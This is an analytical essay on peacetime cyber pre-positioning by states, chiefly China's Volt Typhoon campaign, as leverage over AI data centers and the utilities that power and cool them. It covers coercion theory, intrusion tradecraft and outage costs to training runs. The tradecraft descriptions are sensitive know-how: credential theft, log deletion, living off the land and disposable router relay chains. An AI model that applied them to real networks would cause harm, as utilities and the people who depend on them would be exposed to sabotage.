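# Sabotage access planted in peacetime as leverage over AI data centers and their power supplies

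## Access planted in peacetime and the AI infrastructure it could threaten

Pre-positioned access is unauthorized access to a rival's networks or equipment that a state gains in peacetime and keeps so that it can disrupt them later. The best documented case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign inside US utilities, communications and transport networks. In 2018 the US government also accused Russia of penetrating American energy, nuclear, water, aviation and other networks. Seven years later, *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) reported no sign that Russia had used the access to disrupt anything in the United States. The data centers that train and run AI models rely on the same kinds of power grids and water systems, and have their own control equipment, so planted access could threaten them too.

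Suppose a government finds that a rival has a foothold (one working point of access, such as a stolen account or a compromised router) in the utility that powers a large AI data center. The power is on, the data center is running, and investigators find no damage. The rival may still have gained a great deal, including a chance to stop the data center on a day of its choosing and some influence over what the government does before then. But it may have gained very little, because the government now knows about the foothold and can start removing it.

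US investigators have already seen much of this scenario, but its extension to AI data centers is supposition. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported that court records list the US Department of Energy and power companies among the targets of a yearslong China-backed campaign that used compromised internet-connected devices. Two months later, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who said a three-year operation had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

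### Between spying and attack

Most intrusions begin the same way. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, breaks a cyber operation into five steps: identifying a target, penetrating it, establishing a presence, exploiting that presence and doing harm. A spy stops at the fourth step, copying files, while an attacker continues to the fifth. A state that pre-positions establishes a presence and then mostly waits, keeping its passwords current and learning its way around the network. Brown puts this in a category of its own, between espionage and attack, and compares it to planting explosives for later use.

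Access planted for sabotage differs from espionage in when the intruder benefits. Lonergan and Poznansky compare Volt Typhoon with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that took information from US telephone companies including Verizon and AT&T. The intruders benefited from Salt Typhoon as soon as the data left the network, but access to a power company's controls yields little until somebody uses it. Lonergan and Poznansky therefore argue that there is still time to deter its use, whereas nobody can deter a theft that has already happened. International law neither permits nor forbids spying, Brown writes, and merely entering a network does not amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits. A state can thus go a long way toward an attack before it does anything that the Charter clearly forbids.

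Once an attack disrupts service, its visible effects make clear that the intruder means harm. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) describes a wave of operations by Iran-backed hackers in July 2026, during which at least 12 US states reported attacks on the industrial controllers of water utilities. Utility operators in several states reportedly lost control of their systems and lost water pressure. The paper also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iranian operators shut down a British power plant for four days in August.

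States develop missiles and nuclear warheads mostly on their own territory and can decide later where to aim them. By contrast, *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) points out that most of the work for a serious cyber attack has to happen inside the target's network, and that the result often fits only that network. One of its examples is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Spying code went in before the attack code, and the finished malware would have been useless against centrifuges in North Korea. The US military calls such work operational preparation of the environment, and its 2010 definition includes "actions taken to assure future access and/or control" of a system in anticipated hostilities. The network's owner may find and remove a weapon prepared this way, and the state that planted it cannot simply aim it at another target.

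The same access can serve for both spying and sabotage because both need much the same permissions. Someone logged in as an administrator can read and copy files, but can also delete them or change settings in ways that damage equipment. In the physical world, a defender can usually tell a spy from an invading force by the numbers and the weapons, but Brown notes that this doesn't work on a network, because spies and attackers both want access to as many machines as possible.

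An intruder's purpose can also change once it is inside. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the intrusion behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began as espionage and became an attack only later. The kind of network is only a hint of the intruder's purpose. The controller of a circuit breaker holds few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder there may be preparing for sabotage. A promise never to do damage would not be worth much, because the intruder could break it with the access it already had.

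### Office computers and control systems

How much the rival has gained in the opening case depends heavily on which computers it has reached. A utility's information technology (IT) handles email, billing, staff accounts and documents, and an intruder there can steal or erase data. Its operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and chillers, so an intruder who controls it can change how that equipment runs. In October 2026 attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, and the affected stores had to discard stock. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, cites the episode as a warning to developers of data centers, which also have cooling controllers.

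Access to IT does not by itself give an intruder control of OT. Operators commonly put firewalls and separate logins between the two. An intruder who gets past these barriers still has to learn which command opens which breaker, how the protective equipment will respond, and whether staff can restore operations by hand. A review of the 2015 attack in Ukraine, quoted by Buchanan and Cunningham, rated the attackers' long reconnaissance above their tools and expertise.

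But the barriers between office networks (IT) and control systems (OT) do fail, for example when an office account also opens a control machine or a device still has its manufacturer's default password. In *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory from early 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI judged with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was in IT networks in order to move into OT. They had seen it mainly in IT networks, but in one confirmed case it had reached a control system and was in a position to reach a second. The agencies listed tampering with the heating and cooling of server rooms among the disruptions that such access could allow.

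The phrase "hackers in the grid" can describe anything from a foothold in a billing server to one in a substation controller. An attacker who has reached only the billing server might need months or years of further work before they could interrupt anybody's power.

### Leverage without damage

The idea that unused access could be valuable comes from the theory of coercion. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished the power to hurt from brute force, which succeeds when a state uses it. The power to hurt works best "when held in reserve", because people give way to avoid pain that has not yet arrived. Latent leverage is this kind of influence, which a state gains from being able to cause harm later. For example, a government might hesitate to send its fleet toward Taiwan if it believed that China could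 black out the fleet's home ports, even while every port was working normally.

Victor Atkins and Markus Garlauskas of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argue that Chinese access to the US grid gives Beijing options for coercion, deterrence and signaling, from brief, narrow disruptions in a limited crisis to large attacks in a major war. According to Schelling, however, such options influence a victim only if it knows what the other side wants and believes it can escape the pain by complying. The victim can learn neither from a foothold that nobody has noticed.

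*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) sets out the standard terms for two kinds of threat. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something. China would be practicing deterrence if it warned Washington that West Coast cities would lose power if US ships came to Taiwan's defense. Compellence is a threat meant to make an adversary do something, or stop something already in progress. A state would be practicing compellence if it kept cutting the power to a rival's AI data center until the rival abandoned a project there. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

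Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, a government may not start a crash AI program if it expects a rival to ruin every attempt to train the model. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. The same government might hold back because it expects the rival to black out its cities in return. Access planted in a utility might support either threat, since the substation that feeds a data center may also feed a city.

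All this becomes more pressing in a crisis, which Buchanan and Cunningham define as a confrontation that seriously threatens both sides' vital interests, leaves little time for a settlement and sharply raises the risk of war. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side sees an advantage in striking first. It would be low if, for instance, each side thought it had to use its footholds at once because the other was about to find and remove them.

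### What an AI data center needs, and why governments care

AI infrastructure means the data centers that train or run AI models, together with their chips, cooling, networks and power supply. A large site holds tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. The chips produce so much heat that the densest cabinets need liquid cooling, which depends on working pumps and chillers. Substations and transformers bring in the power, and batteries and generators can cover some interruptions. To train a model, operators run many of these chips together for weeks or months. The chips depend on one another's results, so a fault in one part can halt the whole run. The software therefore saves the model's state at intervals in files called checkpoints. After a power cut, operators can resume from the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since then and the time repairs take, unless the attacker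 has also damaged the chips or the checkpoints.

AI data centers and their power supplies are at fixed, known locations, which is part of why they are of strategic interest. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI with air power because aircraft range widely but take off from and return to places that an enemy can target. In the paper's model, built at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, each country tries to increase its own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and may try to degrade its rival's. The model maps causes and effects qualitatively, so it helps identify where an adversary might apply pressure but doesn't estimate how much damage would result.

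Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that sabotage through a network is attractive because an intrusion into cooling or power controls leaves less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, a third in Bahrain was damaged, and customers in the region lost service. Clancy and Naugle report that about a month later Iran threatened a $30 billion AI data center in the Emirates, though it did not carry out the threat.

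Governments have begun to treat this infrastructure as important to national security, though not very consistently. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy infrastructure, under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support and direct industry for national defense. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi 2026) discusses them as part of the effort to power data centers. According to WilmerHale, the data centers themselves are a concern because they concentrate sensitive data, house advanced chips that US export controls are supposed to keep from adversaries, and rely on control systems that an outsider could manipulate.

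In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Washington to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argued that a single attack could spread across many industries and that the designation would unlock federal help with security. The same month, the White House revised its national security technology strategy and put less weight on data storage and data centers, according to TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage*. This is some evidence that officials have no settled view of how important data centers are, but it is weaker evidence about the danger, since a rival will not use an American list of priority technologies to choose targets.

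### Three claims about planted access

Three claims about the effects of planted access recur in the debate, and all three could in principle be true of the same foothold.

Planted access may deter a state from starting a war, or from racing for dominance in AI, if the state knows that a rival could use the access to shut down its data centers. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, relies on threats of sabotage to deter such a race. This kind of deterrence is difficult because the threatened government has to know enough about the access to fear it, but not enough to remove it.

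Planted access could also make crises more dangerous. A government that discovers an intruder in its grid during a confrontation may be unable to tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to sabotage, and may decide to act first. Buchanan and Cunningham take this risk seriously in a crisis between the United States and China. They acknowledge that surveys, simulations and studies of past incidents have found little connection between cyber attacks and escalation, though none of those incidents was a military crisis between great powers.

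The remaining claim is that planted access encourages imitation, known as mirror-image pre-positioning. A government that finds footholds in its own utilities may plant some in its rival's, either to have a threat of its own or because it assumes there are others it has not found. The claim is hard to test because a state that thinks it might one day fight a war has reasons to plant such access whatever its rival does.

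## Volt Typhoon: what was planted and what it was for

Volt Typhoon is the best case for testing these claims because governments and companies have been investigating it publicly since 2023. They have learned a good deal about how the intruders get in and come back. The intruders' aims are harder to establish. Almost everything published about those aims comes from the governments the intruders targeted or from companies that work with those governments, and China denies any involvement.

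### From Guam to Silent Train

Microsoft published the first detailed account of Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023, alongside a joint warning from the Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, dates the first break-ins to mid-2021. The victims were on the US mainland and on Guam, an American island in the western Pacific whose air and naval bases would matter early in any war over Taiwan. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. That aim doesn't obviously explain why the victims included construction firms and educational institutions.

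The intruders had hidden behind the KV botnet, a set of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Most were old Cisco and Netgear home and small-office routers that the manufacturers had stopped updating. A utility that checked its connection records might see only traffic from somebody's home router. US authorities broke up the botnet under a court order in December 2023. *Silent Train* (2026), a report from Lumen, the US telecommunications company whose researchers had helped to track the botnet, puts the number of routers involved in the thousands. The same researchers had already seen the group using a replacement in November, a month before the takedown.

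In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI published the fullest official account. They had confirmed intrusions in the communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater sectors. In some networks they found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years, which would put the first break-ins around 2019, well before the date in earlier accounts. The agencies were also more confident than Microsoft had been that the group was preparing for sabotage, perhaps partly because they had responded to the intrusions from inside the compromised organizations.

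Some of the victims were small. MixMode, a security company, cites a Massachusetts utility where the intruders had access for nearly a year. The utility, which is the municipal one in Littleton, a town northwest of Boston, supplies both electricity and water. It is an odd target for espionage, and not an obvious one for sabotage focused on the Pacific. The three agencies had noticed that some small victims with weak security provide critical services to larger organizations or important places, which might explain some of these choices. The operators may also have picked Littleton because it was easy to break into.

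The campaign continued after the takedown and the publicity. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company that has helped several victims investigate, found that the group kept attacking US utilities through 2025. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, predicted in The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* that investigators would never find some of the compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries. Dragos also described a second group, which it calls Sylvanite, that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. This division of labor suggests a program with a budget and managers rather than a loose band of hackers.

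By June 2026, JDY, another botnet linked to Volt Typhoon, had doubled in size. Constantin (2026) reported in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* that its operators were scanning the internet for flaws within hours of their disclosure, and that most of the hijacked devices were in the United States.

On August 26, 2026, American authorities seized internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, but that operation targeted a different group from Volt Typhoon. The Justice Department (2026) attributed the platforms to QTFY, whose hackers worked for a company in Nanjing, and listed NASA and the Federal Reserve among the victims. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, added that QTFY had broken into three of the Energy Department's national laboratories in September 2024. According to Cybersecurity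 Dive, the company's paying customers included China's army and its Ministry of State Security. Like Volt Typhoon, QTFY went after power companies and kept its access with stolen passwords, but a Lumen researcher who had followed the group told the same outlet that this was "a classic espionage campaign" with no destructive components.

Two months later Lumen described the system Volt Typhoon had been using since the KV takedown, which Lumen's researchers call Silent Train. Over three years the researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including telephone companies, defense contractors, satellite operators, universities with military ties, and operators of water, energy, rail, shipping and aviation services. Hawaii, California and Texas were the most common locations. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, cautioned in Kapko (2026), *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*,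 that these observations did not cover all of the group's activity.

### How the group keeps its access

CISA, the NSA and the FBI found that Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once it was inside a network and relied mainly on valid accounts, so its foothold in a typical victim's network is a working username and password. People often call the group's access an "implant", but that term means software or hardware placed in a system to keep access or cause an effect, and it fits much of what Volt Typhoon has only loosely. US officials encourage the usage. On a government web page quoted by The Washington Times (2026), they warned that Chinese hackers had pre-positioned malware and access points that could "disrupt and destroy" operational technology.

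The operators first study the target organization's network, security measures and IT staff. They usually enter through equipment that can be reached from the internet, such as a firewall or the system that lets employees connect from home. Sometimes they use a known flaw that the owner has not repaired, and sometimes a zero-day, a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Once inside, they look for an administrator's account and use it to copy the database that holds the network's accounts and scrambled passwords. They can then try to crack the passwords on their own computers, where the victim cannot notice.

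The intruders then lived off the land, meaning they used the network's own tools and valid accounts instead of malware. If someone logs in as a real administrator and runs a program that administrators run every day, antivirus software has no suspicious file to find. The agencies suspect that the intruders sometimes avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so they wouldn't trigger alerts. The intruders also deleted selected log entries.

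Passwords expire and employees leave, so this kind of access stops working unless someone renews it. In one network the group probably copied the account database from three servers over four years, and in another it copied the database twice in nine months. Between these visits the agencies saw little activity beyond exploration of the network, which they took to mean that the operators were maintaining their access and had no immediate use for it.

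The relays have changed more than anything else since 2023. Investigators can map a conventional botnet and try to take it down because its patterns are fairly stable. With Silent Train, the operators link hijacked routers, other internet-connected devices and business equipment into a chain, use it to enter one target, and discard it. Horka told Kapko that the operators could build a new chain in less than two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. They used more than 27 classes of device and kept particular types for particular positions in the chain. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026), a journalist's account of the same research, reports that some visits lasted only minutes and that the operators erased the traces of their activity before the victims noticed them. To return to the same target, they used a new chain.

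*Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) describes the group's focus on central management systems, the software administrators use to configure large numbers of machines at once. An intruder who controls such a system does not have to move from one computer to the next, and so leaves fewer traces. Lumen's researchers linked the group to at least four confirmed zero-days and one likely one in such products. The group also targeted managed service providers, which run other organizations' computers, presumably because one break-in could give access to many customers.

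Some of these intrusions involved implants in the strict sense. Investigators found small remote-control programs that existed only in a server's memory, so a restart would normally erase them. Cisco researchers described KeyDrift, a custom set of malware that maintains access to network controllers. They track its users under a separate name, though the infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train. The KV malware was also an implant, but it was on bystanders' routers, not in the utilities.

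So much of Volt Typhoon's access may be knowledge, such as passwords, network layouts and unpatched flaws. A utility could search every machine and correctly find no intruder, and someone could still log in the next day through a new chain of routers, using a password copied the year before.

### What investigators saw and what they inferred

No investigator has publicly tied a blackout, water failure or transport stoppage to Volt Typhoon. In the cases behind the 2024 advisory, the group was mostly in office networks, apart from the one confirmed move into a control system. The agencies also saw the group test whether control equipment still had its manufacturer's default passwords, and at some sites it could have reached the surveillance cameras. In 2025, according to The Record, Dragos found the group going further, interacting directly with devices connected to OT networks and stealing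 sensor and operational data.

The agencies inferred the intent to disrupt from this behavior, roughly as follows. Many of Volt Typhoon's victims were power and water companies, which hold little information that a foreign government would want to steal. After the operators copied the passwords, they went quiet, and neither private investigators nor the agencies saw them take other data. Yet they came back for years to check that they could still get in. So much effort over a water company's office network is hard to explain unless they wanted to reach something beyond it.

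Later findings complicate this argument by showing that, in at least some intrusions, the group took more than passwords. Horka told Zetter that Lumen had seen the group taking documents about military operations and the structure of networks, and that it seemed to be spying and pre-positioning at once. Many of the Silent Train victims, such as defense contractors and satellite operators, have plenty of secrets to steal. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that in April 2026 CISA and its foreign partners also described Volt Typhoon as one of several groups that used hijacked devices to spy and steal data.

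For the utilities, though, the inference still holds, and the kind of data the intruders took may strengthen it. Dragos reported that the intruders had gained access to the digital maps that utilities use to run their lines and pipes, and judged that such data would help an adversary plan precise attacks on electric and water systems. Readings from a pumping station would be very useful to someone deciding which pump to stop, but of little use to a diplomat or a trade negotiator. This isn't proof, since a military intelligence service might want to know how a base gets its power and water simply to understand the base.

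### Evidence from Washington and Beijing

In their 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, US intelligence agencies described Volt Typhoon as a campaign to prepare access for attacks during a crisis or conflict. They judged that if Beijing believed a major war with the United States was imminent, it might attack American infrastructure to deter military action by slowing decisions in Washington, spreading panic and interfering with the deployment of forces. In their 2026 assessment, they warned of cyber threats to critical infrastructure, including energy, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. In December 2025, Zachary Tudor of the Idaho National Laboratory, which does much of the government's research on control system security, told a House subcommittee that the goal in the utility networks was "long‑term positioning for disruption", The Washington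 Times (2025) reported.

The officials who made these statements were probably drawing on many of the same investigations, so three statements shouldn't count as three times the evidence of one. The intelligence agencies may also have human sources or intercepted communications that they can't discuss. If so, their confidence deserves more weight than the published evidence alone would justify, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

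Chinese military thinking provides evidence that doesn't depend on the intrusions themselves. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham, who wrote with Buchanan about the risks of preparing cyber attacks, argues in her 2025 book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that China built up its cyber, space and conventional missile forces as a substitute for nuclear threats. In her account, Chinese leaders wanted leverage over a stronger opponent in a limited war, but they did not want to threaten to use nuclear weapons first and could not count on winning with conventional forces alone. If she is right, the Chinese military would probably want access to American infrastructure. That makes the sabotage interpretation more plausible in general, but it can't show what the operators in a particular water company were there to do.

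Breached Company, a security blog, presents leaked documents about a Chinese training system called Expedition Cloud as evidence that Chinese operators rehearse attacks on critical infrastructure. According to the blog, the platform records their performance in detail so that trainers can measure and improve the attacks. If the documents are genuine, someone in China has spent money on improving these attacks. But armed forces rehearse many operations that they never carry out, and the existence of a training platform doesn't show who broke into American utilities or on whose orders. The leak is modest evidence that China wants this capability, and weaker evidence for any claim about its plans.

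China has consistently denied responsibility in public. In 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published reports accusing US intelligence agencies of inventing the Volt Typhoon story. The denials are of little help in judging the operation's purpose, because a government would be likely to deny such an operation whether it meant to spy or to sabotage. Chinese officials may be less categorical in private. American participants in a Geneva meeting in December 2024 heard what they took to be a tacit admission.

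### Disruption, coercion or options

At least three accounts of the purpose are consistent with most of this evidence.

On the first account, Volt Typhoon is preparation for war. If China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, it would use the access to slow the American response, perhaps by stopping port cranes, cutting the power to a base or disrupting the railways that carry military equipment. The geography fits this account well. Guam and Hawaii would be central to any American operation in the western Pacific, and Lumen's researchers point out that Hawaii, California and Texas have major military installations and the communications and logistics that support them. The secrecy also fits, since wartime sabotage works best when nobody expects it. The Littleton intrusion and the theft of documents fit less well, though an organization could easily prepare for war and collect intelligence at the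 same time.

A second possibility is that Beijing wants to coerce Washington before any fighting starts, with the threat of blackouts if the United States defends Taiwan. The 2025 threat assessment leans partly this way in its talk of panic and of deterring military action, and Cunningham's account of Chinese thinking gives it some support. One might object that people who mean to threaten somebody don't usually work so hard to stay hidden. I don't think

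 this objection goes very far, because a state can hide its access for years and reveal some of it only when a crisis comes. The bigger weakness is that there is so little evidence of an actual threat. Apart from the ambiguous remarks in Geneva, the public record contains no demand that China has attached to the access.

The third account requires no fixed plan. Chinese agencies may collect access because it takes few resources, takes years to build and might be wanted by their leaders one day. Different customers could then use the same foothold for spying now and for sabotage later. This fits the breadth of the victims, the mixture of spying and positioning that Horka described, and the years the group spent maintaining its access. It also fits what is known about how China organizes such work, since Sylvanite breaks in on behalf of others and QTFY serves several state customers. The account's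 drawback is that it would fit almost any evidence. If the group had broken only into naval suppliers, or only into dairies, one could still say that it was keeping its options open.

The third account seems the best description of the present, and wartime disruption seems the most likely use if China ever acts on the access. The location of the victims and the intruders' interest in operational data are important evidence for this judgment. Coercion before a war is a real possibility, but the case for it rests more on doctrine and official judgment than on anything the intruders have done. New evidence could change this ranking. A private Chinese warning that named a particular utility would be strong evidence for coercion. Evidence that the intruders had prepared and tested commands for specific breakers near a naval base would point toward a war plan.

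### AI data centers and their suppliers

None of the investigators and officials cited here has named an AI data center among Volt Typhoon's victims. This is only weak evidence that the group has stayed out of them, because most victims remain anonymous and US officials, when asked for a total, told reporters that any number "is likely an underestimate", according to The Record. But some of the intrusions date back to about 2019, before the current boom in AI construction, so the operators are very unlikely to have chosen those victims with today's AI data centers in mind.

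The group has broken into the kinds of organizations that such data centers depend on, including electric and water utilities and the telecommunications companies that connect them to customers and to one another. Managed service providers and makers of management software may have privileged access to a data center's computers. California and Texas, two of the three states that Lumen singles out, have many large data centers, but Lumen gives a military explanation for the pattern. None of these sources links a compromised utility to a data center it serves.

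The closest thing to a direct link with AI computing is the Energy Department, whose national laboratories operate some of the government's most powerful computers. Scientists use them for AI, among other things. QTFY entered three of the laboratories, and DiMolfetta's sources mentioned Energy Department facilities in connection with Volt Typhoon. Neither report establishes that the intruders reached those computers or their power and cooling equipment.

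## What an attacker could disrupt at an AI data center, and for how long

Investigators have found footholds mostly in utilities and telecommunications companies, so an intruder using them against an AI data center would start several steps away from the chips. Electricity passes through a substation and backup equipment before it reaches the servers, which also need cooling, control systems and stored data. A failure at almost any of these points could stop the computing for anywhere from a few hours to most of a year.

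An attacker could interrupt a data center's work, destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or spoil a training run while everything appeared normal. The leverage from each depends on how long the effect would last and how sure the attacker could be of producing it. The effects that planted access could produce most reliably generally wear off fastest.

### Power

AI data centers have grown so quickly that estimates from early 2026 are already out of date. Clancy and Naugle used data from the research organization Epoch AI to put Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 751 megawatts (MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 295 MW. By the end of November, Epoch's own estimates for the two sites were 1,037 MW and 824 MW, and the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached 1,246 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW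 on average. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent.

If the utility's supply fails, batteries immediately power the servers until backup generators start. In one large, unplanned test of this arrangement, on July 10, 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, and the line's automatic controls tried repeatedly to reconnect it. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid, all because the data centers' own equipment switched them to backup power and not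 because the utility disconnected them.

Some data center power equipment counts voltage dips. After three within a minute, it typically moves the site to backup power until someone switches it back by hand. This is the main reason about 1,260 MW of data center load stayed off the grid for hours after a fault that lasted only moments. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate loads at 25 to 30 substations, with the largest load at 85 MW.

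A bigger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a cable on another Virginia line pulled out of its fitting, apparently because the bolts had not been tightened properly. According to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, nearly 3,000 MW of load moved to backup power, which raised the grid voltage, and the high voltage then caused roughly another 1,000 MW to disconnect. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the most it has ever seen, and the data centers were back on the grid within 30 minutes. Power Magazine blames this kind of mass disconnection on operators copying the same designs from campus to campus, so that thousands of nearly identical devices react to the same voltage dip.

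Nobody attacked the grid on either occasion, and neither account reports that the computers stopped. The events are better evidence of a danger to the grid than of a danger to AI. A small fault can make many data centers disconnect at once, and the sudden surplus of power raises voltage and frequency for everyone else on the grid. PJM does not expect mandatory rules on how large a voltage dip data centers must tolerate until 2027.

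In a longer blackout, the data center would depend on its generators, which can run for as long as someone delivers fuel. An operator might not buy enough generators to power a gigawatt of training, since a training run can resume later from a checkpoint. But an attacker who only opened a utility's breakers would probably cut power for just hours, as happened in Ukraine in 2015, because staff can close the breakers once they regain control.

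Destroying a substation's transformers would be far more serious. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consulting firm Gladstone AI, found that many critical data center components were on multi-year back-order and named transformers among the parts with strained supply chains. Large sites often have more than one transformer, so losing one might reduce computing rather than stop it. Wrecking a transformer over a computer network is also much harder than switching it off, because protective devices disconnect it when something goes wrong.

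Some operators are avoiding the electric utility. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a campus under construction in Shackelford County, Texas, that will run on its own natural gas plant and should reach about 2,000 MW in late 2028. If such a site has no grid connection, access to the local utility's systems is useless against it. But the site then depends on a gas pipeline and on the computers that control its turbines, and it may have no second supply. Gas turbines were already sold out when Harris and Harris wrote, so a wrecked turbine might take as long to replace as a transformer.

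### Cooling, controls, chips and stored models

If the pumps or chillers stop, the servers have to slow down or shut off within minutes, and the densest ones have the least time. Clancy and Naugle say a rack needs liquid cooling at about 100 kilowatts. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, warns that a cooling failure can damage or destroy hardware. Servers normally turn themselves off before they get that hot, so the likelier result is an interruption that lasts until staff restart the cooling by hand. Spare pumps and chillers shorten the interruption. If the attacker has also broken the pumps, the repair time depends on who has replacements.

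Many sites also need a steady supply of water. Clancy and Naugle estimated water use for the Indiana site at its earlier size by multiplying its power by a typical rate of water use. They got about 458,000 liters, which their method implies is per hour, or roughly 11 million liters a day. Tanks can cover a short interruption, but a town's water utility would struggle to supply that much by truck.

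Control systems are connected to all of this equipment. Some manage the building's temperature and power. Others, called baseboard management controllers, are small chips on each server's main board that monitor temperature and voltage and keep working when the server is off. An intruder who controlled either kind could stop many machines at once. Staff might reload damaged software from a clean copy within hours or days, but repairing boards one at a time could take weeks at a site with tens of thousands of chips.

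AI chips are expensive and scarce, and a company that lost all of them might wait many months for more. But if an attack destroyed only a tenth of the chips and the software could spread the work over the rest, a 90-day training run would take about 100 days.

Stored models are easy to copy, so a careful company can protect them better than anything else in the data center. Without backups, a company could lose more from deleted files than from a blackout. If an attacker erased every checkpoint on the 60th day of a training run, the company would lose 60 days of work even though its equipment was undamaged. Keeping a copy offline at another site limits the loss to the work done since the last copy. The American Security Project cites a claim by hackers linked to Ukraine's security service that their 2024 cyberattack destroyed a data center that served Russian military, energy and telecommunications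 organizations.

### What an outage costs a training run

Among 13 notable models from 2025 for which Clancy and Naugle had data, the median training run took 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, and the longest took 135 days. Suppose a company plans a 90-day run, saves a checkpoint every half hour, and loses power for 6 hours. Engineers then need 12 hours to restart the machines, remove faulty ones and reload the last checkpoint. The run also loses the work done since that checkpoint, which is at most half an hour's worth. In total, the outage delays the run by about 18 hours, less than 1 percent of its planned length.

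If each outage sets the run back *L* hours and a new one begins every *T* hours, the run makes progress for a fraction (*T* − *L*)/*T* of the time. With *L* at 18, that fraction is one half when *T* is 36. To halve the run's progress, an attacker would therefore have to black out the site every day and a half, or about 60 times in 90 days. Defenders would be searching for the attacker's foothold after the first outage, and few footholds would last through a week of repeated blackouts.

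The restart time is the least certain number here. If engineers had to spend five days inspecting everything for damage, the operator would lose nearly 6 percent of the run to the same 6-hour outage. An attacker could therefore gain something just by making the operator afraid to switch the machines back on.

An attack would cost a site far more time if it broke equipment that takes months to replace. A site left idle for six months waiting for a transformer would lose about 240 times as much time as it did in the 6-hour outage, enough for two full training runs, and the attacker would have to succeed only once. Access that can only switch equipment off should therefore be assessed separately from access that can break it, even if both are in the same utility. Most of the access that investigators have reported for Volt Typhoon would support switching equipment off rather than breaking it,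 and often only after further work.

The operator can also resume a training run at a second site, after a delay of hours or days, if that site has recent checkpoints and enough free chips. Free chips are hard to find because demand for computing already exceeds supply, and a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates the power, cooling and AI hardware, according to the American Security Project. Only five sites in Epoch AI's data have more than about 630 MW, and their owners bought the chips there for use rather than as spares. A company could still free chips by pausing less urgent work, since big data centers rarely give all their capacity to one training run.

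Spreading a single training run across several sites can make it easier to disrupt. If the chips at all the sites have to exchange results continually, a failure at one may stall the others, and the attacker has more sites to choose from. Spreading the run out protects it only if the software can continue without the failed site.

### Sabotage that nobody notices

The arithmetic above assumes that the operator knows when the trouble started. Chips that occasionally return wrong answers, or training data that someone has altered, might not stop a run. If the fault began on day 10 and engineers found it on day 70, the last trustworthy checkpoint would be 60 days old. They might also never find it, and blame their own design for the model's poor performance.

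Stuxnet is a precedent of sorts for hidden sabotage, since it did its damage while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Harris and Harris report that national security professionals they interviewed thought China might deniably sabotage a leading American AI company if it came close to superintelligence. That is a forecast, and they don't describe any training run that has been sabotaged.

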